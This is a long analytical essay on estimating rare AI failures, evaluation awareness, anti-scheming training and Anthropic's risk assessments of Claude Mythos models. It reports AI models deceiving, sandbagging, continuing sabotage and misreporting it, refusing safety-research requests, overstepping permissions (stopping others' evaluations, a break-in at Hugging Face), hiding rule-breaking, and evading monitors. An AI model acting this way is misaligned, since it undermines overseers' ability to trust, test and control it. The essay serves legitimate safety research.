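Every misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 study occurred at least about twice per 100,000 replies. A failure serious enough to cause a catastrophe would have to be much rarer, or it would already have happened. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in a simulation of a million conversations is

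1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So the simulation would show no failures nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, researchers would have to replay about 30 million conversations.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean result is worth. If researchers see no failures in n conversations, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

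(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For a million replayed conversations, the bound is 3 failures per million. At that rate, a billion conversations could include 3,000 failures. The bound holds only if the replayed conversations resemble future ones.

Comparing two models is even harder. As with the halved catastrophe rate earlier, detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate takes about 65 failures across the two models. If the old model fails once in 10 million conversations, that requires roughly 430 million conversations per model. A developer could therefore make a model twice or half as dangerous without any visible change in its simulation results.

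OpenAI has used the method on its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions. If that last result covers all 54,000 tasks, the true rate of such attempts could still be as high as one in 18,000. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

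People ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor. The relevant conversations may not exist yet, so larger samples would not solve this problem. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare but severe dangers.

### Making rare failures more frequent

Importance sampling lets researchers study a rare failure with fewer samples by making the failure more common and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. Researchers build an unsafe version that gives the same harmful answers once in ten tries, a thousand times as often. In 500 tries, they see about 50 harmful answers. They count each one as a thousandth of an answer, which gives 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000.

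In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made such unsafe versions by altering the internal signals of five small open-weight models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions harmfully when asked each one once, but answered 74% harmfully at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

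This method gives the chance of a harmful answer to a known question, but not how often people will ask that question or which questions the researchers missed. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change that chance by several powers of ten.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from a mathematical formula instead of choosing questions. They move step by step towards prompts with more extreme results and multiply the probabilities of the steps. They tested this method on replies that were far too long or repetitive. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models under the same formula, but Eshra and colleagues stress that they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

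### Extrapolating from near-failures

Another approach is extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied it to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

They start from the fact that a refusal can be more or less secure. A model might refuse one dangerous request 99 times in 100 and another 999,999 times in a million. A tester who tries each once will probably record two refusals, but the first request is much closer to succeeding. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability p that each request produces the bad behaviour and convert it into a score:

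ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ tends to fall along a straight line:

log(share of requests above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Researchers fit this line to the test's ten highest scores and extend it. In the invented example below, they have tested 1,000 requests, and each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds 0.5 to the expected highest score.

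| Number of requests | Score of the riskiest request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

In the test, even the riskiest request almost always fails, but the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that works about one time in five.

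The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested range, and that the test contains the same kinds of request as real use, including the kinds that turn out to be most dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so the remaining errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave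 forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, which favoured the method, because real attackers change their approach when something fails. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, since measuring the chance of any useful answer takes much more computation. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million.

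### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, independently tested the method on WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast probability was about 60 times too low.

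A forecast based on the highest test scores can fail when the test is too small to include a rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 uses a trick that works much better than anything else. A test of 1,000 requests will probably contain no example of it, so the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests. A line through those scores may fit perfectly and still miss the trick, which will turn up about 20 times in 100,000 real requests. A better statistical method wouldn't help, because the test data contain no information about the trick.

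Angell and colleagues had more success with extreme-value forecasts, accurately predicting both average and worst-case harm on questions they had held back. The method seems to work when the new requests are similar to the tested ones, but a catastrophe is more likely to come from a request or situation nobody thought to test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained small models so that their worst failures would fall closer to the line. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation game and about 60 in a game where the model has to keep a password secret. The training also made the worst failures less severe. Goodhart's law could apply here too. In the password game, the score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this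 by reading longer replies and found no leaks.

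## Training against deception when models recognise tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to deceive people. Deception in their tests fell about thirtyfold. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could get the same scores as an honest one.

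Replaying ordinary conversations, as in the GPT-5 study, largely avoids this problem but reveals little about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Researchers therefore test for scheming in invented situations, which models more easily recognise as tests.

### The anti-scheming training

Current models don't follow secret plans consistently from one situation to the next, so OpenAI and Apollo measured something simpler. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explains how the training worked:

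1. The researchers wrote up to a page of rules, which forbid covert actions and tell the model to refuse openly if it can't do a task honestly.
2. They gave o3 and the smaller o4-mini tasks that a model could complete only by secretly breaking an instruction, and showed it the rules while it worked.
3. They kept the attempts in which the model acted honestly and referred to the rules in its reasoning. They then trained the models to imitate these attempts without seeing the rules.
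4. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, on similar tasks. They rewarded only the model's actions, because rewarding its reasoning could teach it to write whatever the grader wanted to read.

In some of the training tasks, the model could resolve the conflict honestly. Without these, it could have earned full marks by refusing everything.

The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 situations in total, that covered many kinds of deception left out of the training tasks. They counted a case only if someone had read the model's reasoning and found a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates.

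| | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | about 32-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

OpenAI measured deception in the realistic conversations by a different method, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, the difference between a 30-fold and a twofold reduction is large, and OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why. One possible reason is that the models recognised the 26 evaluations as tests. Another is that those multi-step evaluations resemble the training tasks more closely than ordinary chats do.

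### Better conduct or better recognition

After the training, the models said more often that they were in a test. By a strict count, o3 did so in about 2% of cases before and about 5% afterwards.

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed mentions of a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted a mention into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the recognition themselves.

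The effect is real but much smaller than the effect of the training. A simple equation shows how much recognition would be necessary to explain the whole fall. If r is the share of tests that the model recognises, then

measured rate = r × rate in recognised tests + (1 − r) × rate in unrecognised tests

Suppose the training only taught o3 never to deceive in tests it recognised, and left its deception rate at 13% everywhere else. The measured rate would then fall to 0.4% only if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests. It mentioned a test in only about 5% of cases, so it would have to recognise nearly all the others without saying so.

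Reading more of o3's answers to the same tests can't rule that out. Researchers have to vary whether the model recognises a test and see if its behaviour changes, or observe it when it doesn't suspect a test. The result could show whether risk has risen or fallen, because if training teaches a model to conceal its deception better, the score improves while the model becomes more dangerous.

### Recognition without comment

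Models can recognise many tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test record and one real-use record, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

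These models were not accurate enough to recognise 97% of such tests without also mistaking much real use for tests. If a model's ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 80% on this measure and recognises 97% of tests would also mistake about three quarters of real use for tests. It would then behave well in most real use too. Apollo's scenarios may be much easier to recognise than the average test in this collection, which would weaken this argument.

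A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in each of six open-weight models that distinguished test questions from real chats fairly well. Yet at least 94% of each model's replies contained no sign of recognition, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which replies did. The pattern may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions. But when the researchers artificially strengthened it, the models they tried this on talked about tests more, so it has some connection with recognition.

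Recognition doesn't always change behaviour either. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early study, measured how often models gave safe replies to forbidden requests. DeepSeek-V3 did so 55% of the time normally and 100% when the researchers told it about the evaluation. DeepSeek-R1, given records of its earlier tests, recognised the evaluation 92% of the time but gave a safe reply only 7% of the time. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't show how wrong the score is.

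### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The output of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released soon after the anti-scheming study, mentioned tests far more often than o3's had. Hobbhahn puts the rate of such mentions at 54% by Apollo's strict count. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo said it couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

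Anthropic investigated by changing the model's internal activity. Its researchers identified patterns associated with recognising a test and weakened them while the model worked. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives results for three sets of invented scenarios in which the model had an opportunity for serious misconduct:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct with recognition suppressed |
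|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 varied temptations) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% is the highest result among all the patterns Anthropic tried on the honeypots. Most of the others gave 1–5% or no misconduct, and picking the highest of many results exaggerates the effect. But when Anthropic disturbed ten randomly chosen patterns by the same amount, the model never misbehaved, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misconduct. Anthropic could not rule out that the patterns it weakened also carried some of the model's sense of right and wrong.

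The older Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. The most effective suppression undid roughly three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but less than a fifth of its improvement on research sabotage. These shares are rough, because an artificially altered model isn't the same as an unaltered one that believes a situation is real. They suggest that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, but that the honeypot score exaggerated the improvement.

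Anthropic points out that the model may not have been hiding anything, since recognising a test could remind it of its ethical principles. In longer automated tests, the extra misconduct was mostly going along with harmful instructions, and the model did not begin to pursue harmful aims of its own. Relying on the score is still a problem, because real situations may not remind the model of its principles.

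Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts that resembled the honeypots. Anthropic dropped these prompts for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Tim Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but that suppressing its recognition of tests had little effect on its misconduct. Hua tentatively suggests that the new training made the model's good behaviour depend less on thinking it was being tested. He adds that Anthropic had not eliminated all talk of tests, so the model may still have recognised some tests despite the suppression.

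Later results are mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour in that model, especially cooperation with misuse. This could mean Opus 4.6 would help with misuse more often in real life than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about tests much more than earlier models did, but reported only modest effects on behaviour.

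Some evaluators have stopped relying on scores they consider unrepresentative. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a passage that Simon Willison quotes. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

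### Reasoning about grades

Models can learn to think about tests without safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied an early version of o3 that OpenAI was training only to be more capable. The training included no alignment tests, but over part of it, the model went from saying it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to saying so in 20.6%.

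They use "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade, reward or monitor the model. This can be useful in any training that rewards high marks, because a model that recognises what a task is meant to measure is more likely to do what earns the reward, whether or not that is the right thing to do.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the model at the end of this capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also had safety training. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons or to stop writing its metagaming down. They say they are still working on a way to distinguish the two.

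In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the two versions and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more thought about grading doesn't always produce a better safety score. Li and colleagues add that a model may behave badly in a test because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake, which would make the score too alarming.

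Training against metagaming could make it harder to see. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk, warns that no clear solution avoids the risk of making models' recognition of tests less visible but no less common. Developers also turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then improve their models' scores on those tests. Misbehaviour they miss doesn't become a test, so repeated rounds may favour models whose failures are hard to notice.

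### Selecting on a score and adapting to it

Goodhart's law can apply even if no model recognises a test, simply because developers choose the model that scores best. Suppose a developer has many candidate models and

score = true safety + error

True safety varies between candidates around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The error averages zero, also has a standard deviation of 10, and is unrelated to true safety. Both follow bell curves. A candidate's expected true safety is then

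50 + ½ × (score − 50)

The ½ is the variance of true safety divided by the variance of the score, or 100 ÷ (100 + 100). Each extra point of score goes with half a point of extra safety on average, because high scorers tend to be both safer and luckier. The best of 100 candidates will, on average, score about 85 and have a true safety of about 68. A developer can reduce the role of luck by averaging four tests with independent errors, which would raise the gain in safety per point of score from 0.5 to 0.8.

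Suppose training leaves a model's true safety at 50 but teaches it to recognise tests and behave better in them, which adds 20 points to its score each time. Averaging over more tests won't remove this error, because it always raises the score.

| | Expected score, original test | Expected score, fresh test | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer of 100 candidates | 85 | 68 | 68 |
| Model that adapts to tests | 70 | 70 | 50 |

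A fresh test reveals the best scorer's luck. It doesn't reveal the adaptation unless the model fails to recognise the fresh test.

Selection can hardly explain the thirtyfold fall in covert actions, since OpenAI and Apollo didn't pick two lucky models from many candidates. Adaptation could still explain part of the fall, even though they built their 26 evaluations separately from the training tasks.

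### What fresh and realistic tests have found

Training on a narrow set of tasks changed behaviour on a much wider set, which is a reason to take the lower scores seriously. The trained models usually cited the anti-deception rules as their reason for acting honestly, even though the rules were no longer shown to them. But sometimes a model ignored the rules, cited them and deceived anyway, or invented a rule that required deception.

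The change also lasted through further training. The researchers gave a model that had been through the anti-scheming training more coding practice, using over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. It also cited the rules less often, down from 81.5% of cases to 65.8%.

In a harder test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5. Anti-scheming training then reduced both the sabotage and the secrecy, and when the model still attempted sabotage, it tended to announce it. However, hostile prompts could bring the hidden sabotage back, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

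The realistic ChatGPT conversations are the best evidence that the training changed behaviour in ordinary use, because models have less reason to suspect they are being tested in them. Deception roughly halved in these conversations, which is probably a better guide to what users would see than the thirtyfold fall. But OpenAI acknowledges that the conversations don't capture complex scheming.

Researchers are trying to make high-stakes tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI company sabotages safety research, and whether it can distinguish the simulation from real use. Developers can also examine real work, as Anthropic has done with its own staff's use of Claude. Hobbhahn expects every realistic test to stop working eventually, because smarter models will recognise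 it.

Measurements of realism can be misleading even when the conversations are real. Li and colleagues found that models from all three companies rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to the last nine messages with new ones didn't remove the difference. A test could therefore look realistic partly because of which model wrote the conversation.

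If researchers had tests that differed in realism by known amounts, they could plot how often a model misbehaves against how easily it recognises each test. A model whose good behaviour depends on recognising tests should misbehave more often as they become harder to recognise. The tests would need to offer equally strong incentives to misbehave, because differences in those incentives could produce the same pattern.

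GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one safety test is hard to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond what it is permitted to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI later revised Astra's system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. A model can't have practised during training on a test built afterwards, but it may still recognise it as a test.

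The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs of one contrived test. It argues that Astra may also have recognised the test in other runs without mentioning it. That is possible, but reading Astra's reasoning can't settle it, because the argument treats Astra as recognising the test whether or not it mentions it. Suppressing Astra's internal recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a better check.

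## Claude Mythos Preview: better behaviour scores, higher assessed risk

A model's behaviour can improve while the risk from using it grows. Anthropic concluded that this was true of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, which it gave to a few technology companies in April 2026. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". (An aligned model behaves as its developers intend.) But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

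### How the scores changed

Anthropic's main behaviour test is an automated audit. One AI model sets up an invented situation, plays the user and tries to provoke misconduct, and another model scores the result. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations on each model it compared.

Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. A new test measures whether a model under time pressure will damage other people's work to finish a task. Mythos Preview did so in 0.3% of cases, less often than any earlier Claude model in the comparison.

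The size of some improvements is hard to judge. Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which one of the two models had done something destructive, and replayed them up to just before that point to see what each model would do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. A test built from an old model's failures also makes a new model look safer if the new one is equally reckless but in different situations.

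A few results got worse. An outside partner gave the models research work in which an AI had already begun small acts of sabotage, and checked whether they continued the sabotage. It also checked whether models that did so described their work in a way that matched their reasoning.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the sabotage | 3% | 12% in an early version, 7% in a later one |
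| Output conflicts with reasoning, when it continues | 5% | 65% |
| Refuses some or all of a request for help with AI safety research (a separate test) | 12% | 18% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and misrepresented it about 30 to 50 times as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers this a fairly narrow weakness because the model had become better at resisting similar attempts to draw it into ordinary misuse, such as work on weapons, and was less likely to compromise research on its own. In the partner's other tests, Mythos Preview never started such sabotage unprompted, but the partner warned that the models could probably tell they were being tested.

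### Greater ability, wider use and less supervision

Anthropic explains the higher risk by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the clients may be in more danger than with a novice.

Greater ability raises the risk from an AI model in several ways. A skilled model can do more damage if it acts badly, especially if it is good at breaking into computer systems. It often solves problems in ways users don't expect, which makes its work harder to check. Because it usually does well, people also give it more work and more access, and watch it less.

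An invented example shows how these changes can outweigh better behaviour:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Bad actions per million tasks | 10 | 2 | ÷ 5 |
| Bad actions per year | 10 | 20 | × 2 |
| Damage per bad action | $1,000 | $2,000 | × 2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $40,000 | × 4 |

The behaviour score has improved by 80%, but expected harm is four times as high. To keep expected harm at $10,000, the developer would have to reduce bad actions to 0.5 per million tasks.

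The example leaves out weaker supervision. Suppose the damage figures refer to bad actions that nobody stops in time, and that people used to stop nine in ten but now stop eight. The share that gets through doubles, and expected harm rises eightfold overall.

The public version of Anthropic's report contains no estimate of how much use, access or damage per action has grown, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Mythos Preview. If bad actions became half as frequent per task, the risk rose only if the other factors together more than doubled. That is plausible for a model that Anthropic's staff began to use for work lasting hours or days, but it is an assumption about use, and behaviour tests can't confirm it.

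### Attempt and success

Anthropic splits its risk estimate into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Its report covers harm that the model causes by itself, but not honest mistakes or people's deliberate misuse of the model.

The harm in question is usually a step towards a disaster. For instance, a model might falsify safety research so that a later, more powerful model escapes control. Anthropic is most concerned about steps that could greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half or more. The rating is therefore not a yearly probability of catastrophe. If such a step had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 10% to 15%, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe.

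Anthropic examines six pathways and grades each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate. It grades none as strong.

| Pathway | Reasons to expect no attempt | Reasons to expect failure or limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work on purpose across much safety research | Moderate: no sign of such a tendency. Weak: training rewards good work on similar tasks | Moderate: staff check its work. Weak: monitoring |
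| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Moderate: no sign of such a tendency | Moderate: monitoring. Weak: staff check its work |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Moderate: no sign of such a tendency | Moderate: monitoring. Moderate: other security |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate: no sign of such a tendency | Weak: data checks. Weak: better checks in future |
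| Copying itself to outside computers and operating there | Moderate: no sign of such a tendency | Moderate: limited harm even if it succeeds. Weak: monitoring. Weak: other security |
| Running an unsupervised copy of itself inside Anthropic | Weak: it might start one to finish a task. Moderate: no sign that it would then use the copy for harm | Weak: monitoring. Weak: checks on computer use |

Several moderately strong reasons to think a model is safe can together imply a very low risk if they are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model would attempt sabotage and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss it. If these are independent, the chance of undetected sabotage is 1%. But a model that has hidden its intentions throughout the tests is probably better than average at hiding its actions. If monitoring would miss 60% of such a model's attempts, the chance is 3%.

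Anthropic uses the same tests of a model's ability to act covertly to infer that Mythos Preview could neither have hidden bad intentions from the testers nor reliably evade monitoring in use. In one of these tests, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when they reasoned at length, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. If the tests understate its ability, both inferences become weaker.

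Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which would give monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose it has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% if n is large. Anthropic points out that the model would therefore have about a 63% chance of attacking never or at least twice.

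That 63% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it combines a 37% chance of no attack with a 26% chance of two or more. If there is any attack at all, the chance of more than one is only about 42%. That chance would exceed half only if the model attacked more than about 1.26 times on average. Anthropic has some evidence that its models can't control precisely how often they do something, but a model that attacked less often than this would usually give monitors only one chance to catch it, when it attacked at all.

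The chance of success also depends on what information the model has. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's main monitoring system. The monitors caught all or nearly all of the misconduct in several of Anthropic's test sets but almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best method. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find that method without being able to practise against the monitors, and admits that it relies heavily on "security by obscurity". A single safeguard score would not show that the monitors' performance depends on the attacker's knowledge.

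### A misaligned model that the audit missed

Anthropic acknowledges that none of its tests of covert ability "directly capture the specific tasks" that the pathways would require. Its testers measure whether a model can hide a side task in an artificial setting, then use the result to judge whether it could secretly weaken a real safety experiment. The error could go either way. The tests may be too hard, because the model's instructions contain the secret and it may reveal something by accident. A model could also do badly on purpose. In one research test, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good results and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

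Anthropic has also tested its audit on models it deliberately made to misbehave. In the latest of four such tests, it trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked with the same memory file in several sessions. The audit didn't find the problem. Anthropic says its monitoring of real use does detect this behaviour, so monitoring might have caught what the audit missed.

Anthropic counts the three earlier exercises as successes. In one of them, though, the automated audit found only seven of ten planted behaviours when run without human help. One of the three it missed was a subtle form of deliberately poor research, which is the first of the six pathways.

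Three successes in four exercises are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even if one treats the exercises as a random sample. The strength of the evidence from a clean audit depends heavily on where in that range the true rate lies. If someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.1% with a detection rate of 99%, but only to about 8% with a rate of 19%.

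### Misconduct in everyday use

Anthropic discovered the most serious misconduct when its staff used early versions of Mythos Preview. Before that, for the first time, the company had kept a new model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff tested its alignment. They found no sign of hidden goals and recommended allowing the model in those tools.

Anthropic saw the worst behaviour only later, in a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, for instance, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful. In a few cases the model tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim.

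The tests missed this partly because it was rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, far too few for a short round of testing to reveal. Anthropic also says that its automated audit couldn't imitate the very long sessions in which the worst incidents happened, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

Even the early versions scored better than Opus 4.6 on tests of how a model chooses to act. Anthropic therefore attributes the higher number of incidents mainly to greater ability and wider use. Elsewhere, it attributes a smaller part of the increase to slightly worse behaviour of this kind in the early versions. If that is right, the scores did not reflect either the change in the model's behaviour or the changes in how people used it.

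Anthropic then trained the model further and saw no severe incidents of this kind with the final version. It kept its audits and monitors out of training and designed the new exercises to differ from its evaluations, so that the model wouldn't merely learn to pass tests. This makes Goodhart's law less of a worry. But a technical error let the scoring program see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. That could have taught the model to write reasoning that earns a better score, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had.

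### Ratings and breaches later in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released a somewhat more capable model in two forms. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the general public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models. In pilot use, it got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had.

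Anthropic added two risk pathways because many more organisations could now use the model, which might undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions in major governments. Anthropic can monitor those places much less closely than its own staff's work.

If the comparison with the mountain guide is right, Mythos 5's slightly greater ability, slightly worse behaviour and much wider use should all raise the risk. But Anthropic left its rating at "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It argued that Mythos 5 was no better at hiding its actions, that its terms and safeguards discourage rival developers from using the model for major AI research, and that the public already had access to Opus 4.8, which carried similar risks. These are reasons to think the increase in risk was small, but they don't show that there was none, and a verbal rating can stay the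 same when risk rises slightly.

The wording also varies within the same document, where the alignment risk is "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for a later version, Mythos 5.1. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Without numbers, nobody can say whether the change from "very low" to "low" means 10% more risk or ten times as much.

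All these ratings are the developer's judgements. Anthropic has more information than any outsider and published many findings that reflect badly on its own work, but it also sells the models. It withheld some passages of its report from the public, though it planned to show them to some outside reviewers. A year with or without a catastrophe would not settle whether "very low" was correct, partly because the rating is imprecise.

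In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed cases in which AI agents had done things nobody had authorised, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Scores from before the summer had given only a partial warning of such behaviour. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggested it recognised these actions as wrong. Readers of that report could have expected more incidents, but had no basis for predicting how many or whom they would harm. OpenAI built its test of whether models exceed their permissions only after the break-in, so that test could not have provided a warning.

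The break-in also shows how easy it is to leave some occasions for harm out of an estimate. It happened during a test, which someone counting only customers' use of AI agents would have left out.

### What incident counts measure

A model can't avoid real incidents by behaving well only in tests. But the number of incidents also depends on how much people use the models. In the invented example above, the total number of bad actions doubled even though the model took a fifth as many per task. Dividing incidents by tasks would correct for this, as long as the tasks in both years were similarly difficult and dangerous.

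The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents in one year and investigators find 30% of them. If there are 80 the next year but better monitoring finds 60%, the recorded count rises from 30 to 48 even though fewer incidents occurred.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share found | 30% | 60% |
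| Incidents counted | 30 | 48 |

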